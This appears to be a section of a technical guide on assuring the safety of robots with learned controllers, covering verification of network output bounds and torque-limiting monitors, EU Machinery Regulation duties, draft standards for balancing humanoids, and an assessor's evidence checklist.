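Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range. An engineer can apply it to the network, the monitor's code, or a model of the whole machine.

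For a network, the property is often a bound on the output. Take a tiny network with one input x, between −1 and 1, whose output in newton-metres is

u = 10 × max(0, 2x) + 10 × max(0, −2x)

Each maximum lies between 0 and 2, so a simple calculation puts u between 0 and 40, which is too wide a range to prove that u stays below 35. However, the two maxima can never both be positive. If the verifier splits the input range at zero and bounds u separately on each half, it gets a range of 0 to 20 both times, which proves that u stays below 35.

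Larger networks need many more splits. The rover's network has 200 units of this kind, which allows up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations, although a good verifier can rule out most of them in groups. The proof covers only one set of weights, so each retraining requires a new proof. If the last layer already has a fixed bound, such as tanh, proving the output range adds nothing. Verification is more useful for conditions that link input and output, for example that the network never commands more than 0.26 m/s towards a person within 20 cm. Even then, the proof assumes that the camera measures the distance correctly.

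The monitor's code is a better target for proof because it is short and stays the same when the network changes. For a clipping function, the engineer proves that every possible input, including "not a number" and infinity, is either rejected or gives an output between −35 and 35 N·m. The proof does not show that 35 is the right limit, because the same method would prove that the code enforces 350 if somebody had typed that instead.

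For very simple code, testing can be as complete as a proof. A single-precision number has 2³² possible values, about 4.3 billion, and a computer that tests 100 million a second can try them all in 43 seconds. If the monitor also uses the previous command, there are 2⁶⁴ pairs to test, which would take about 5,800 years. If both commands are 16-bit integers, there are only 2³² pairs, and the test again takes 43 seconds. Using small integers in the monitor can therefore make it much easier to check.

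| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the network's output range | These weights keep to the bound for every input in the stated range | New weights, other inputs, faults after the network |
| Proof of the monitor's code | The code follows its written rule for every input | Whether the rule is right; faults in the compiler or processor |
| Proof about a model of the arm | The modelled arm stays in its safe region | Wrong mass, friction or delay |
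| Worst-case commands and faults | The real arm kept to its limits in the cases tested | Other cases, and wear |
| Contact measurement | The force and pressure at the points tested | Other postures, tools and loads |

Proofs and tests can each catch problems that the other misses. Only tests on the real humanoid showed that Muraccioli and colleagues' monitor still allowed some violations, but no practical number of tests could cover the 2⁶⁴ pairs above.

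### European law from January 2027

In December 2026, the European Union's Machinery Directive still applies. The Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027, but machines that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before then can stay on sale. Machinery built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories is exempt. A nerve stimulator without moving parts does not meet the definition of machinery.

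The regulation turns several of the measures in earlier sections into legal duties:

- The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could create a hazard, including during a learning phase.
- A control system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and varying levels of autonomy must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.
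- In such machines, software-based safety systems must allow recording of data about their safety decisions, with each record kept for a year.
- For any machine, a log of interventions and of safety software versions must cover five years from each upload.
- Users must be able to test the safety functions where applicable, with any special equipment that the manufacturer has to supply.

Stricter approval applies when machine learning performs the safety function itself. Annex I, Part A covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and similar systems built into a machine. Third-party assessment is compulsory for both, according to *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law. For a built-in system, only that system must be assessed, not the whole machine. On a plain reading, Part A covers a contact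 detector that keeps learning and cuts motor power, but not a learned controller whose arm relies on a conventional torque limit.

Conventional logic units for safety functions are in Part B. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), manufacturers can declare the conformity of Part B products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

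It is unclear whether a network with fixed weights counts as self-evolving, because the regulation's definitions do not include the term. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, observes that most networks stop learning before use, but argues that a system can still qualify if it was designed to adapt its behaviour based on earlier training. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* applies this to pre-trained models that adapt during operation. The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" suggests that a contact detector that always gives the same answer to the same input would not qualify. A manufacturer should settle the question with a notified body before finishing the design. The notified bodies' coordination group lists a sheet on these two categories in its *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

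The European Union's rules for AI in machines changed again on 27 July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. The AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers should in principle not need two separate assessments, but that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes.

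Standards and guidance are also incomplete. In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards under the new regulation yet covered AI. Until they exist, a high-risk system that meets the relevant harmonised standards under the AI Act is presumed to conform on those points. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026) reports that the Commission has been checking existing standards for gaps, including in AI-based safety functions, and plans to list incomplete ones with restrictions. IBF Solutions reports that the official guide is due in the fourth quarter of 2026 and that draft chapters are available. A manufacturer who relies on the September 2026 listing of ISO 10218-2 under the old directive has to check whether the standard is also listed under the new regulation.

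### Robots that must balance

The power-loss test is hardest for a robot that falls without power. Under the regulation, a power failure must not create a hazardous situation or make any moving part fall. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the design must come as close to it as possible. The manufacturer of the 40 kg humanoid, which releases 275 J when it falls, would have to justify how close a backup battery and a controlled crouch come to meeting these requirements.

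ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial mobile robots of this kind. They have "actively controlled stability", which means they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have legs or wheels, and any number of arms. The standard excludes robots used in homes or in places open to the public, and robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. A second part will cover integrating the robots into applications.

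In June 2026, the ISO project record showed that the standard for balancing robots was a committee draft under consultation, an early stage at which requirements can still change. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a component maker in the working group, dates the start to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which points to completion in mid-2028. DIN lists a parallel European project that began in March 2026. Until the standard appears, manufacturers can use the draft to identify hazards to consider, but they cannot claim conformity with a published standard for balancing robots.

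### A checklist for an assessor

An assessor of the 4 kg arm should ask for:

- the limit for each body part and type of contact, with its source and the posture that makes it hardest to meet;
- a calculation of the highest force, speed and energy that the hardware allows with every software limit removed;
- the integrity level of each safety function, and the evidence for it;
- recordings of worst-case command tests through the network's real interface, including the highest value in each run;
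- results for every injected fault, with the arm moving, stationary and pressing on an instrument;
- contact measurements with the instrument's calibration date, sampling rate and error;
- the longest measured reaction time, and the trigger calculated from it;
- a list of everything the controller and the monitor share, with the effect of each failure;
- the assumptions behind every proof, and a measurement that supports each one;
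- the software versions and settings under test, in a form that somebody can compare with the arm on the factory floor.

A missing item does not always mean the arm is unsafe. If the hardware calculation shows the motor cannot exceed the force and speed limits in any posture, a slow monitor matters much less. But if the arm depends on the monitor to stay within those limits, a missing reaction time for the monitor is enough to withhold approval.

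Later changes reopen some of this evidence:

| Change | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network outside the safety functions | Interface and timing checks, and how often the network triggers each safety function |
| Retrained network inside a safety function | All detection and delay tests, and any proof that depends on the weights |
| New tool or heavier load | Effective mass, stopping distance, contact force and pressure |
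| New drive, motor or firmware | Stored limits, worst-case commands, reaction time and power loss |
| New or relocated sensor | Error bounds, frozen-sensor test and independence |
| New table or fixture near the arm | Places where the arm can trap somebody, and the contact measurements there |

Under the recitals to the European Union's regulation, the original risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees, including planned retraining. An unplanned change is a "substantial modification" if it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and makes certain new protective measures necessary. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment. If a factory fits a blade to the arm and therefore has to add a guard and alter the safety controls, it must carry out a new assessment even if the network and its torque limit stay the same.
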